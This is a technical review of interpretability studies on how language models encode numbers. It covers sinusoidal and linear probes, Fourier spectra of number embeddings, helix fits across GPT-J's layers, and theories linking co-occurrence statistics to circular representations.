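A flexible probe might succeed even if the embeddings had no regular pattern, so Kadlčík and colleagues ran two controls. In one, they replaced the embeddings with random vectors. In the other, they kept the real embeddings but shuffled which number each one belonged to. Accuracy was 0 in both. The shuffled control is more informative because it preserves everything about the vectors as a set, including their lengths and how they cluster. The probe must therefore depend on a regular relation between a number and its vector.

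The result is weaker evidence that this relation consists of pure waves. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by an overlapping group, points out that the probe doesn't enforce a strictly sinusoidal structure. $W_{\text{out}}$ can blend the fixed waves in any proportion, and a blend of many waves can have almost any shape. Still, the binary probe could also blend its digits in any proportion and did worse, and the sinusoidal probe did poorly on the one table without regular waves. So waves at least describe these tables much better than the alternatives the researchers tried.

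### Why earlier probes found only rough values

Earlier studies had concluded that models represent numbers less precisely. In *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested GloVe and word2vec, which are fixed tables of word vectors, and the outputs of two early language models, BERT and ELMo. They trained two probes, a linear regression and a three-layer network, to predict the value of each number in a random 80% of a range, then tested them on the other 20%.

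For the numbers 0 to 999, the errors (root mean square) were as follows:

| Vectors | Linear probe | Three-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 275 | 293 |
| word2vec | 29 | 19 |
| GloVe | 23 | 14 |
| ELMo | 22 | 13 |
| BERT | 64 | 29 |

A probe that always guessed the middle of the range would have an error of about 289, so the random vectors gave the probes no useful information. The real vectors clearly contained the numbers' approximate size, but with a typical error of 14, a probe can seldom name the exact number. In a separate test, a probe using GloVe vectors found the largest of five numbers of similar size 78% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. These results were surprising at the time because nobody had trained the vectors to represent quantities.

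In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) argued that larger models encode numbers linearly. They gave LLaMA-2 and Mistral-7B addition problems with numbers of 2 to 10 digits and trained a linear probe to predict the base-2 logarithm of each number. The predictions correlated very strongly with the true values at every layer. A small neural network did no better as a probe, so the researchers concluded that the models encode values linearly, or nearly so. Yet in every layer, fewer than half of the predictions were within 1% of the true number. The researchers suggested that the models might use a stronger, non-linear encoding that the probe could not read, or that the encoding might be imprecise.

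The strong correlation does not show that the probe can distinguish nearby numbers, because the numbers ranged from 10 to almost 10 billion. The dataset had equally many numbers of each length, so a probe that detected only how many digits a number has, and always guessed the average logarithm for that length, would explain about 99% of the variation in the logarithms. Yet it could not tell 5,678 from 5,679. After the first block of LLaMA-2-7B, the actual probe's predictions closely followed the number of digits.

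The sinusoidal probe gets better results from number embeddings because it needs much less precision from any one part of the vector. Suppose the row for 437 contains a rough size and a wave with period 10. A linear probe has to estimate the number, on a scale from 0 to 999, with an error below 0.5. If noise makes the size look like 434, the probe outputs 434. It can't use the wave to correct this, since a weighted sum of waves that repeat every ten numbers adds the same amount for 437 as for 427 and 447. A probe that compares candidates can combine the two sources. If the size is between 430 and 438 and the wave fits a last digit of 7, the number is 437.

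We can see the same thing in the scores. Take an idealized embedding with waves of periods 2, 5, 10, 100 and 1,000, all equally strong, and a probe whose codes match them exactly. If the true number is $n$, the score of a candidate $m$ is

$$\sum_{T} \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi (n-m)}{T}\right).$$

The right answer scores 5, because every cosine is 1. The next number up scores only 2.12, mostly because the wave with period 2 is at its opposite extreme. A candidate that is 10 too high has the right last digit, so the three shortest waves match perfectly, but the wave with period 100 brings the score down to 4.81. A candidate that is 100 too high also scores 4.81, because of the wave with period 1,000. The waves identify the right answer in combination, because the short ones lower the scores of its neighbours and the long ones lower the scores of distant numbers with the same last digit.

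A neural network could in principle learn to do this without being given the waves. But the three-layer probe of Wallace and colleagues was trained on only about 800 numbers, and nothing in its design favoured a repeating pattern. This probe did better than the linear one, but its predictions were still far from exact. The network in Zhu and colleagues' study did no better than the linear probe, so its failure is weak evidence against a non-linear code.

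Kadlčík and colleagues say their result contradicts the finding that models encode numbers linearly. Their own comparison supports this for the embedding tables, because the linear probe did worse than the sinusoidal one on the same rows. It doesn't settle much about the models Zhu and colleagues studied. LLaMA-2 and Mistral-7B split numbers into single digits, so their embedding tables have no row for 437, and Zhu and colleagues probed the running vectors after each block instead. The two descriptions are also partly compatible. A vector can contain both waves and a component that grows with the number, in which case a linear probe will find the number's approximate size and miss the rest.

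### How similar the tables of different models are

Even if many models have wave-like number embeddings, those embeddings may differ from model to model. Their coordinates can't be compared directly, because two models' vectors may have different numbers of dimensions, and even when the numbers match, column 12 in one model doesn't correspond to column 12 in the other. Štefánik and colleagues therefore compared how the vectors are arranged relative to each other, using representational similarity analysis. This method measures the similarity between every pair of vectors within each model, then compares the two models' lists of similarities. For 1,000 numbers, each list has 499,500 entries.

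They did this for the input embeddings of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. As a baseline, they repeated it with 1,000 random tokens that all the models share. Agreement was higher for the numbers than for the random tokens in every pair of models, including pairs from different families, although some models, particularly the Phi ones, matched the others less well.

This shows that the models arrange numbers more similarly than they arrange other tokens, but it doesn't show that they share the waves. Two models would also agree more on numbers than on a random set of tokens if both just placed numbers of similar size close together, because random tokens have no such common order.

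Štefánik and colleagues addressed the waves more directly by comparing Fourier spectra. For each model, they reduced the embeddings with principal component analysis, applied the Fourier transform, and ranked the frequencies by strength. To score a pair of models, they took the top $k$ frequencies of each and divided the number in both lists by the number in at least one. For example, if one model's top three periods are 2, 5 and 10 and the other's are 2, 5 and 100, the lists share two of four periods, and the score is 0.5. With $k = 63$, every pair scored 1, so all eight models had the same top 63 frequencies.

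Štefánik and colleagues chose $k = 63$ as the cutoff between the frequencies that carry the pattern and those that are only noise. They tried different values of $k$ and chose the highest at which even the worst-scoring pair of models had a perfect score. The full agreement is therefore a result of how they chose the number, and the finding is that the cutoff could be as high as 63. This is far more agreement than chance would produce, since 1,000 numbers allow 500 different frequencies, and two random rankings of them would have only about eight of their top 63 in common.

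But random rankings may be too weak a baseline. In the made-up table, the steadily growing column was strongest at the lowest frequencies, and any table that changes gradually with the number will show something similar. Some of the 63 shared frequencies could be the lowest ones. Those would show that all the models represent size, and only the rest would show common repeating patterns. The score also doesn't depend on the order within the top 63, so the strongest frequencies might differ between models.

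For lists longer than about $k = 250$, the random tokens agreed better across models than the numbers did. Štefánik and colleagues point out that a few frequencies account for much of the strength in the number embeddings, whereas the random tokens have a flatter spectrum. Far down the list for numbers, the ranking is mostly noise, so disagreement there is only weak evidence against a common pattern. The disagreement does mean that the frequency result supports a claim only about the strongest part of the spectrum, not about the embeddings as a whole.

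The paper's claim in its title that the pattern is "universal" also depends on which models were tested. Štefánik and colleagues left out models with more than 30 billion parameters because of hardware limits. This excluded OLMo 2 32B, the one model in the earlier study by Kadlčík and colleagues whose embedding table clearly lacked the pattern, but also Llama 3 70B, which has clear waves, so the limit removed evidence on both sides. Still, the perfect agreement comes from a sample without the known exception, and from three model families that all have a separate token for each number up to 999. The broader survey by Fu and colleagues includes much larger models and quite different designs, but it supports only the weaker claim that nearly every model has spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10.

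## When a pattern in the embedding table is usable information

A spike at period 10 doesn't guarantee that a number's last digit, such as the 7 in 437, can be read from its embedding. Fu and colleagues found these spikes in many kinds of models, but when they tested a simple decoder on the same embeddings, it couldn't read the last digit from some tables with strong spikes.

Their decoder was a linear probe that predicts the remainder when a number is divided by $T$. For $T = 10$ the remainder is the last digit, and for $T = 2$ it shows whether the number is odd or even. For each possible remainder, the probe computes a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates and adds a constant, then picks the remainder with the highest result. Attention and the MLP also begin by computing weighted sums of the vector they receive, so a linear probe can detect roughly what the first block could extract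 in a single step.

This test needs less special design than a test for exact values, because a hundred of the numbers below 1,000 end in 7. Researchers can train the probe on about ninety of them and test it on the other ten.

### Why power at a period is necessary but not sufficient

The formula for $F_k$ given earlier measures the wave that repeats every $N/k$ numbers. The power of that wave is the squared length of $F_k$, divided by $N$. A last-digit pattern can include waves with shorter periods than 10, so Fu and colleagues add up the power of all the waves that fit into period $T$. When $T$ divides $N$, the total is

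$$\Phi_T = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{\ell=1}^{T-1} \lVert F_{\ell N/T} \rVert^2.$$

From here on, "the power at period $T$" means this total.

Now sort the numbers into mod-$T$ classes, so that for $T = 10$ all the numbers ending in 7 form one class. Let $e(n)$ be the embedding of the number $n$, $\mu_r$ the average embedding of class $r$, and $\mu$ the average of all the embeddings. Then define

$$\mathrm{Tr}(S_B) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{r} \lVert \mu_r - \mu \rVert^2, \qquad \mathrm{Tr}(S_W) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} \lVert e(n) - \mu_{n \bmod T} \rVert^2.$$

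$\mathrm{Tr}(S_B)$ measures how far apart the class averages are, and $\mathrm{Tr}(S_W)$ measures how widely the numbers scatter around the average of their own class. ($S_B$ and $S_W$ are matrices that record this spread direction by direction, and the trace, $\mathrm{Tr}$, adds it up.) The power at period $T$ determines the distance between the averages:

$$\mathrm{Tr}(S_B) = \frac{\Phi_T}{N}.$$

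This works because averaging over 7, 17, 27 and so on cancels every wave that doesn't repeat every ten numbers, leaving only the waves in $\Phi_{10}$ in the class averages. The power at every other nonzero frequency becomes scatter within the classes.

Power at period $T$ is therefore necessary. If $\Phi_T = 0$, all the class averages coincide, and Fu and colleagues prove that no linear probe can then do better than guessing. But power is not sufficient, because for any amount of power, some table exceeds it and still allows no linear probe to beat guessing by more than a tiny margin.

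The claim about zero power is slightly too strong, because it holds for logistic regression, which Fu and colleagues used to train their probes, but not for every linear rule. Column B of the made-up table in the previous section is 1, 0, −1, 0 and has no power at period 2. Its entries average 0 for both even and odd numbers, so logistic regression on the whole column learns nothing about parity. But the rule "even if the entry is above 0.5, otherwise odd" is right for three of the four numbers, and a non-linear probe that uses only the entry's absolute value can be right for all four.

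### A table with the same power and different answers

To prove that power isn't sufficient, Fu and colleagues construct a table with a single column:

$$e(n) = A\,(n \bmod T) + B \left\lfloor \frac{n}{T} \right\rfloor.$$

The term with $A$ depends only on the remainder. The term with $B$ increases by $B$ with each complete block of $T$ numbers. If $T = 5$, $N = 25$ and $A = 1$, the number 13 leaves a remainder of 3 and has two complete blocks below it, so its entry is $3 + 2B$.

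The average entry of class $r$ is $r + 2B$, and the average of the whole column is $2 + 2B$. The five class averages therefore differ from the overall average by −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, whatever $B$ is. The mean of the squared differences is 2, so $\Phi_5 = 25 \times 2 = 50$.

With $B = 0.1$, the numbers with remainder 0 have entries from 0 to 0.4, those with remainder 1 have entries from 1 to 1.4, and so on. Four cuts in the gaps separate the classes, so a linear probe scores 100%.

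With $B = 10$, the entries in order are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 20 and so on, and the remainders repeat 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. A linear probe on a single column can only divide the line into intervals, at most one per class. At best, it can do something like assign the numbers 0 to 20 to class 0, which is right five times, and give each of the last four numbers its own interval. That gets 9 of 25 right, or 36%, compared with 20% for guessing. In a longer table, the few extra correct answers at the end make little difference, and the score falls towards 20%.

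The power at period 5 is 50 in both cases, but the scatter within the classes, $\mathrm{Tr}(S_W) = 2B^2$, rises from 0.02 to 200.

This small example doesn't quite illustrate a *spike*, though. With $B = 10$, the other frequencies have a combined power of 5,000. Only about 18 of the total of 50 belongs to the wave with period 5 itself, compared with 108 and 53 at the two neighbouring frequencies, so the plot would show a dip there. A larger example from the same paper, with $T = 10$, $N = 1{,}000$, $A = 5$ and $B = 31$, keeps a visible peak. By the same arithmetic, the peak is about 2.6 times as high as its neighbours, while no linear probe can get more than about 11% of the last digits right.

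Two tables whose spectra differ only at frequency zero can give a probe very different accuracy. If we put the two terms in separate columns, the row for $n$ becomes $(A\,(n \bmod T),\; B \lfloor n/T \rfloor)$. The two terms never have power at the same nonzero frequency, so the spectrum matches that of the single column except at frequency zero. But a probe can now ignore the second column and read the remainder from the first, so it scores 100% even with $B = 10$, compared with 36% for the single column.

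The spectrum can't distinguish them because it adds up the power over all the columns and loses track of direction. A probe needs a direction $v$ along which the class averages are far apart and the classes themselves are narrow, which means a high value of

$$\frac{v^\top S_B\, v}{v^\top S_W\, v}.$$

Fu and colleagues show that the spectrum only loosely constrains the best value of this ratio. The upper and lower limits they derive from $\Phi_T$ differ by a factor of $T - 1$ times the condition number of $S_W$. The condition number is the scatter in the widest direction divided by the scatter in the narrowest. It was 8,569 for one of their trained models, so at $T = 10$ the upper limit is about 77,000 times the lower.

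### The same spikes in models that differ in what a probe can read

That model was an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of it. Fu and colleagues trained it alongside a transformer and Gated DeltaNet, a recent recurrent design, on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text. The transformer and Gated DeltaNet had about 300 million parameters each, and the LSTM had somewhat fewer. All three used Llama 3's tokenizer, so each number from 0 to 999 was again a single token.

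They scored the probes on held-out numbers with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for guessing:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T}.$$

As a percentage, $\kappa$ is 0 for guessing and 100 for a perfect probe. At $T = 10$, a $\kappa$ of 85 means the probe gets about 87% of the last digits right.

| Source of the number vectors | κ, odd or even | κ, last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 85 |
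| Gated DeltaNet | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM with residual connections | 85 | 39 |
| LSTM | near 0 | near 0 |
| Frequency of each number in the text | near 0 | near 0 |

All the sources had spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. The plain LSTM had more power at period 10 than the transformer, but its best ratio of between-class to within-class spread was about a hundredth of the transformer's. Its periodic signal lay in directions where numbers with the same last digit also differed greatly.

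The transformer reached 85 when trained with Muon, a newer optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's weights), while the LSTM was trained with the more common AdamW. The difference in optimizers doesn't explain the gap, because a transformer trained with AdamW still reached 72. Neither optimizer was consistently better, and Mamba-2, another recurrent design, did slightly better with AdamW.

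The last row uses only the list of number frequencies, with no model. Studies of large text collections support the idea that its spikes come from people's preference for round numbers. Woodin, Winter and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English*, counted more than 1.7 million numbers in the British National Corpus and found that round numbers are more common than other numbers of similar size. Jansen and Pollmann (2001), in *On Round Numbers*, reported that frequency also depends on roundness in Dutch, German and French.

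A number's frequency is a poor guide to its last digit, however. Woodin and colleagues also found that small numbers are much more common than large ones, so 7 and 997 have very different frequencies even though both end in 7. Roundness would not distinguish 503 from 507. The spectrum of the LSTM's number embeddings closely resembles that of the frequencies, which led Fu and colleagues to suggest that the embeddings contain little besides frequency information.

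Residual connections, which add each layer's input back to its output, partly fixed the LSTM, cutting the condition number from 8,569 to 1,048. It is unclear why they help. An LSTM with four layers instead of twelve did as badly as the original, so depth can't be the whole problem. These results come from a few small LSTMs trained in one way, and they don't show that an LSTM can never learn readable digits.

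### What in the text makes the last digit readable

Frequencies alone can produce the spikes, so something else in the text must make the digits readable. To find it, Fu and colleagues repeatedly trained the same transformer on damaged versions of the data.

In one version, they replaced every number with a random draw from the overall distribution of numbers, so each number stayed about as common as before but was unrelated to the text around it. In another, they replaced the numbers in a document with a run of numbers from other documents, so the numbers still followed each other naturally but didn't fit the words. They also limited what the model could see by cutting the text into short windows or into segments with only a few numbers each.

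| Training data | κ, last digit |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers per segment | 77.2 |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most two numbers per segment | 53.0 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| One number per segment | 45.0 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped between documents | 28.8 |
| Every number drawn at random | near 0 |

The spikes were nearly identical in every row. Someone who looked only at the spectra would conclude that none of the damage had mattered.

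The words around a number seem to be the most important source of information. A model that never saw two numbers together still reached 45.0, while a model that saw natural sequences of numbers in the wrong documents reached only 28.8. Other numbers nearby help too, since the score rises steadily as the segments include more of them. The segments probably exaggerate this effect somewhat, because where numbers are close together, a segment with one number is also very short, so the model loses ordinary context too. It is unclear which features of ordinary text separate numbers ending in 3 from numbers ending in 7.

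### How patterns of co-occurrence produce circles

There is a mathematical account of how such information can give embeddings a regular shape. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, studied word-embedding methods such as word2vec, which learn only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. Let $P_i$ be the frequency of word $i$ and $P_{ij}$ the frequency with which $i$ and $j$ occur together. These methods approximately choose vectors whose dot products match

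$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_i P_j)},$$

which is positive when two words occur together more often than their separate frequencies would predict.

Suppose that for the four seasons $M_{ij}$ is 1 for a season with itself, 0 for neighbouring seasons and −1 for opposite ones. The vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) have exactly these dot products, and they lie on a circle. They are the only such arrangement, up to rotation and reflection. The method does not take the cyclic order of the seasons as a separate input. The circle arises because $M_{ij}$ depends only on how far apart two seasons are.

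Karkada and colleagues prove more generally that if the co-occurrence of words on a cycle depends only on the distance between them, each main direction of the embeddings is a sine or cosine wave. The Fourier transform of the co-occurrence pattern gives the strength of each direction. Real text only has to fit the assumption roughly. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extended the theory to other kinds of symmetry in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*. They found that distance alone explained 87% of the variation in how months co-occur in a sample of Wikipedia. The month embeddings matched the predicted circles with an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 after shuffling the labels.

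When Karkada and colleagues removed all the information about which months co-occur, the months still formed a circle in the right order in embeddings from English Wikipedia. Words like "ski" and "beach" are also tied to particular times of the year, so each month's co-occurrence with them is enough to place it on the circle. Similarly, the model trained on segments with only one number each still learned a good deal about last digits from the surrounding words.

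The theory also fits the result for randomly drawn numbers. $M_{ij}$ compares co-occurrence with what frequencies alone would predict. If every number is a random draw, 437 and 438 have the same relation to each word, so co-occurrence can't be used to distinguish them.

The theory explains the decimal spikes less well. Karkada and colleagues use months, historical years and US states as examples. Co-occurrence between years falls smoothly with distance, so the theory predicts that slow waves are strongest and that faster ones get steadily weaker. The same pattern among the numbers 0 to 999 would produce a smooth curve for size and no spikes at periods 10, 5 and 2. Spikes would appear only if co-occurrence rose again at distances of 10, 20 and so on. It may rise for 30 and 40, but if it doesn't rise equally for 33 and 43, co-occurrence depends on more than distance and the theorem no longer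 applies.

Pairwise co-occurrence also seems to account for only part of what the transformer learned. Fu and colleagues trained word2vec on the same 10 billion tokens, and its last-digit score was 29.3, compared with 85.4 for the transformer. A table built directly from co-occurrence counts scored 27.1.

### Models that learn only addition

Readable digits can come from training data other than ordinary text. Fu and colleagues also trained transformers from scratch on only addition problems, and whether the pattern appeared depended on how the tokenizer divided the numbers.

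In addition problems with numbers of up to nine digits, the tokenizer splits each number into groups of three digits. To add 123,456 and 700,800, the model has to predict the tokens "824" and "256". The last group comes from 456 + 800 = 1,256, where the 1 carries over and leaves 256. Each output token is therefore a remainder on division by 1,000, which also determines whether the number is even and what its last digit is. All the models trained on these problems, with both optimizers and both random seeds, developed sharp spikes and nearly perfect scores for $T$ = 2, 5 and 10.

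In the other experiment, the two numbers and their sum were all below 1,000, so each was a single token. These sums never wrap around, and the training examples would be the same if the rule were addition modulo 1,111, so training does not favor decimal patterns. The spectra differed between optimizers and seeds, and the probes stayed near chance for every $T$.

One of these single-token models, trained with AdamW, nevertheless learned to solve problems it hadn't seen. The same setup with another seed never did. So a model can learn to add even when a linear probe can't read the last digit from its embedding table.

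The need to compute remainders doesn't by itself explain why the periods are 2, 5 and 10, because any period that divides 1,000 would also fit. Fu and colleagues point out that 10 is the product of 2 and 5, which have no common factor. The remainders on division by 2 and by 5 therefore determine the last digit together, so a model can split the problem into two smaller ones. They tested this by writing the numbers in other bases. In base 15, the probes were perfect for 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, which isn't a product of two smaller numbers with no common factor, the spikes fell at arbitrary frequencies and the probes stayed at chance. These results fit the explanation, but base 16 is the only base tested that isn't such a product, and even there a model could in principle have treated odd and even numbers separately.

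### What a spectrum can establish

If the spectrum of the number embeddings has no power at period $T$, a logistic-regression probe fitted to the whole table can't recover a number's remainder mod $T$. Power at that period means that the average embeddings of the mod-$T$ classes differ, but finding out whether individual numbers can be told apart by remainder requires testing a probe on numbers left out of its training.

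For large pre-trained models, inferring from a spike that a digit was readable would usually have been right. Fu and colleagues probed eight of them, from the smallest GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion parameters, and every score for $T$ = 2, 5 and 10 was 98 or higher. They didn't test OLMo 2 32B, which Kadlčík and colleagues found to lack the regular pattern. The spikes at these periods didn't reliably indicate what else the tables contained. Remainders on division by 3 were unreadable in both GPT-2 models but almost perfectly readable in Llama-3-8B, at 99.8. Only DeepSeek-V3 had a high score for $T$ = 7.

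A successful probe still doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Throughout the layers, a probe can recover a circle of months at the month's token, and moving six steps around that circle would give the answer. But when the researchers took the relevant part of the vector from a middle layer and inserted it into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to output 14, or sometimes 114, and never a month. In the month question, it had added 6 and 8 as in any other sum, and only later converted 14 into February. The circle may help the model recognise August as the eighth month, but the model does the addition with periodic features, whose periods include 2, 5 and 10.

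## The code for a number from the first layer to the last

Kadlčík and colleagues could read a number's exact value from its input embedding. Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for similar waves in the later layers. At every layer of GPT-J, they fitted a formula made of waves to the number vectors, then replaced the vectors with the formula's output to see whether the model could still add.

### Fitting a helix to the vectors

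Each prompt gave GPT-J two numbers from 0 to 99 to add, and the fit is to the vector at the position of the first number, $a$. GPT-J computes the vector at each position only from the text up to that position, and the text before $a$ never changes, so this vector depends only on $a$. Each layer has 100 such vectors to fit, one per number, and each has 4,096 coordinates.

The formula for the vector that enters layer $\ell$ is

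$$h_a^{\ell} = C\,B(a)^\top, \qquad B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k}\right].$$

With the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, $B(a)$ has nine entries. For 37 they are

$$B(37) = [37,\ -1,\ 0,\ -0.81,\ 0.59,\ -0.31,\ -0.95,\ -0.68,\ 0.73].$$

Only the first entry and the last two differ between 37 and 47, because the two numbers are at the same point on every wave that repeats within ten numbers. (The sine with period 2 is 0 for every whole number, so only eight entries contribute to the fit.) Each column of the matrix $C$ gives the direction and strength of one entry's contribution to the vector. The straight-line entry turns the circles into a helix.

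Kantamneni and Tegmark chose the periods 2, 5 and 10 because the vectors leaving layer 0 have spikes at those periods. They added 100 because it was also strong and because we write numbers in base 10. To find $C$, they reduced the vectors to 100 dimensions with principal component analysis, fitted the coordinates to $B(a)$ by linear regression, and converted the result back to the model's 4,096 dimensions. The reduction should lose no information, since 100 points can't vary in more than 99 directions.

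To test the fit causally, they patched the helix's approximation of a number's vector into a run with a different first number, and measured how much the original answer's score rose, on average, over 100 pairs of prompts. For comparison, they also patched in the real vector, an approximation from its nine strongest principal components, the helix's waves without its straight line, and a polynomial with nine powers of $a$. They repeated this for five other tasks. The table gives the real vector's largest rise at any layer, and each substitute's largest rise as a percentage of that.

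| Task | Rise with real vector | Helix | Waves only | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 8.34 | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| $a - 23$ | 7.45 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| $a \div 5$, rounded down | 5.48 | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| Remainder of $a \div 2$ | 0.98 | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| $x - a = 0$, find $x$ | 6.70 | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

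For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the real vector's effect and the polynomial only 37%. The helix also recovers more of the effect than the principal components do. This is probably because the short waves are weaker than the long ones, so principal component analysis can drop them even though the model needs them to get the last digit right.

The principal components did better than the helix on three of the other tasks, so the vectors must contain something useful that the helix doesn't capture. One of these tasks, $x - a = 0$, only requires the model to repeat the number.

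Nine adjustable columns might fit 100 vectors by chance, so Kantamneni and Tegmark ran several controls. When they fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and inserted the vectors it predicted for the other 20%, it still outperformed the principal components. When they shuffled the numbers before fitting, inserting the fitted vectors had no useful effect. Removing the helix's few directions from the real vectors damaged the model's addition about as much as removing the whole vectors.

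However, they fitted a new matrix $C$ at every layer. Their results show that each layer contains a helix the model can use, but not that it is the same helix in the same directions. Suppose the embedding is $C_0 B(a)$ and a block adds $D B(a)$. The sum is $(C_0 + D)B(a)$, which is also a helix, whatever directions $D$ uses. So we would see a helix at every layer whether the model carried the embedding's pattern along unchanged or wrote a new pattern over it.

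### The jump across the first block

Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix had far less effect when they inserted it before layer 0, in place of the embedding, than when they inserted it just after layer 0.

The two prompts differ only in their first number, so swapping that number's entire embedding turns one prompt into the other and must have the full effect. The shortfall therefore comes from whatever the helix leaves out of the embedding. The four waves may be only a small part of what GPT-J's table contains about a number. Or they may be clear enough in the table, but the first block uses other details of the embedding to produce the waves. The jump is compatible with both explanations, so it doesn't show that the table lacks waves. It does show that a helix is a good summary of what the later layers use but not of what the first block uses.

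The importance of the first block fits with a study of arithmetic in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, ran prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced the output of one MLP or attention head, at one position, with its output for an unrelated prompt such as "21 + 17 =". If $r$ is the right answer, $r'$ the answer to the unrelated prompt, and $P$ and $P^*$ the model's probabilities before and after the replacement, the effect is

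$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*(r') - P(r')}{P(r')} + \frac{P(r) - P^*(r)}{P^*(r)}\right].$$

The first MLP had a noticeable effect at the positions of the two numbers and the operator, while the MLPs in the middle and late layers had one at the last position, where the model predicts the answer.

The replacement leaves the number's real embedding in the residual stream and changes only what the first MLP adds to it. If later layers relied on the embedding alone, this change would have made little difference, so the result shows that they use what the first MLP adds. We can't infer from it how often they would fail without that addition, because $E$ can be large even if the model's answer stays the same. For example, if the probability of $r'$ rises from 0.1% to 1% while that of $r$ falls from 90% to 60%, $E$ is 4.75 and the model still gives the right answer.

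Nikankin and colleagues also examined what the first MLP in Llama3-8B computes. They ran the numbers from 0 to 300 through the model and recorded how strongly the MLP's most important neurons responded to each one. One neuron responded to numbers that end in 8, another to numbers above 100, and a third to numbers near 17 or 170. When a neuron responds, the MLP adds that neuron's fixed vector to the stream, so each of these properties gets a direction that later layers can read.

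These features differ in kind. "Ends in 8" repeats every ten numbers, and combining the waves with periods 10, 5 and 2 could approximate it. "Above 100" is a step function. "Near 17 or 170" seems to reflect how the numbers are written, since 17 and 170 aren't close in size and don't end in the same digit. If a model adds features like these, the helix would fit well but not completely. However, the neurons come from Llama3-8B, while the table of fits comes from GPT-J.

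Nikankin and colleagues borrow the term "effective embedding" for the first MLP. In Llama3-8B, a token's position affects only the attention steps, and none of the attention heads that matter for arithmetic move information between the numbers before this MLP. The MLP's contribution to a number's vector therefore depends almost entirely on the number itself. One could run every number through the first block once and store the results in a table to compare with the input embeddings. Only a few of the MLP's neurons would be needed to make this table useful, since the model still did arithmetic well when Nikankin and colleagues kept 1% of them and fixed the others at their average values.

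### A stricter probe, and real sentences

Štefánik and colleagues followed the numbers through all the layers, in six models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Phi 4 families. Their new probe lacks the earlier sinusoidal probe's freedom to blend waves. It compresses a vector $x$ into $d$ features, assigns one sine wave to each, and gives a candidate number $n$ the score

$$\text{score}_n(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \alpha_j \sin(\phi_j + \omega_j n)\,(W_{\text{in}}x)_j.$$

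Training adjusts the compression matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ and each wave's amplitude $\alpha_j$, phase $\phi_j$ and frequency $\omega_j$. With 100 waves, 300 values determine the codes of all the numbers from 0 to 999, so the probe has little room to store an arbitrary code for each one. The probe can still use waves other than those in the embedding table's spectrum. The frequencies start out evenly spaced between 0 and $\pi/4$, so every wave begins with a period of at least eight. Training can shorten the periods, but high accuracy doesn't show that the probe learned periods of 2 and 5.

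Štefánik and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer and tested it on numbers absent from its training data. The numbers appeared in recipes, legal texts, mathematical problems and medical records, from a collection of about 700,000 passages. Most earlier studies had used isolated numbers or bare sums.

Both sinusoidal probes, the old one and the stricter one, were over 80% accurate in nearly every case and over 90% accurate in most. They did better than the linear and other probes from earlier work. Most of the scores below 80% came from the first and last layers, so a number's value stays readable through the middle of the model, in a form that waves describe well. These scores are lower limits, since a better probe might find more.

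### Reading one layer with another layer's probe

Because each layer had its own probe, these scores show that every layer has a readable code, but not that the code is the same across layers. To test that, Štefánik and colleagues applied each layer's probe, unchanged, to all the other layers. In Llama 3.2 1B, most probes worked nearly as well on distant layers as on neighbouring ones, and the exceptions were again the first and last layers. The team also trained a probe on all layers but one and tested it on the one left out. Its accuracy was close to 100% on every intermediate layer in all six models.

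What this means for the embedding table depends on whether the researchers count the embedding as the first layer. If they do, the model changes its number code in the first block and then keeps the new one. If they count the first block's output as the first layer, the change happens in the second block, and the test didn't include the embedding.

The paper doesn't define the term, but most of the evidence points to the embedding. An appendix on the same results contrasts the hidden layers with the "input/output embeddings", and a caption describes a strong separation between the two in the Llama models. The layer counts also fit. Llama 3.2 1B has 16 blocks and Phi 4 has 40, but the captions count 17 and 41 layers, as they would if the embedding were included. (The count of 31 for OLMo 2 7B, which has 32 blocks, fits neither reading.)

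Štefánik and colleagues suggest that numbers are harder to read at the two ends of the model because their features there also carry information about ordinary language, which interferes in real sentences. This can't explain the result at the first layer if that layer is the input embedding, because the embedding of "437" is identical in every sentence, whatever the surrounding words. Something else must then explain why these probes did worse on it than the nearly perfect probe of Kadlčík and colleagues. The training data may explain the difference, because real text contains far more small and round numbers than numbers like 873, whereas Kadlčík and colleagues showed their probe every training number equally often.

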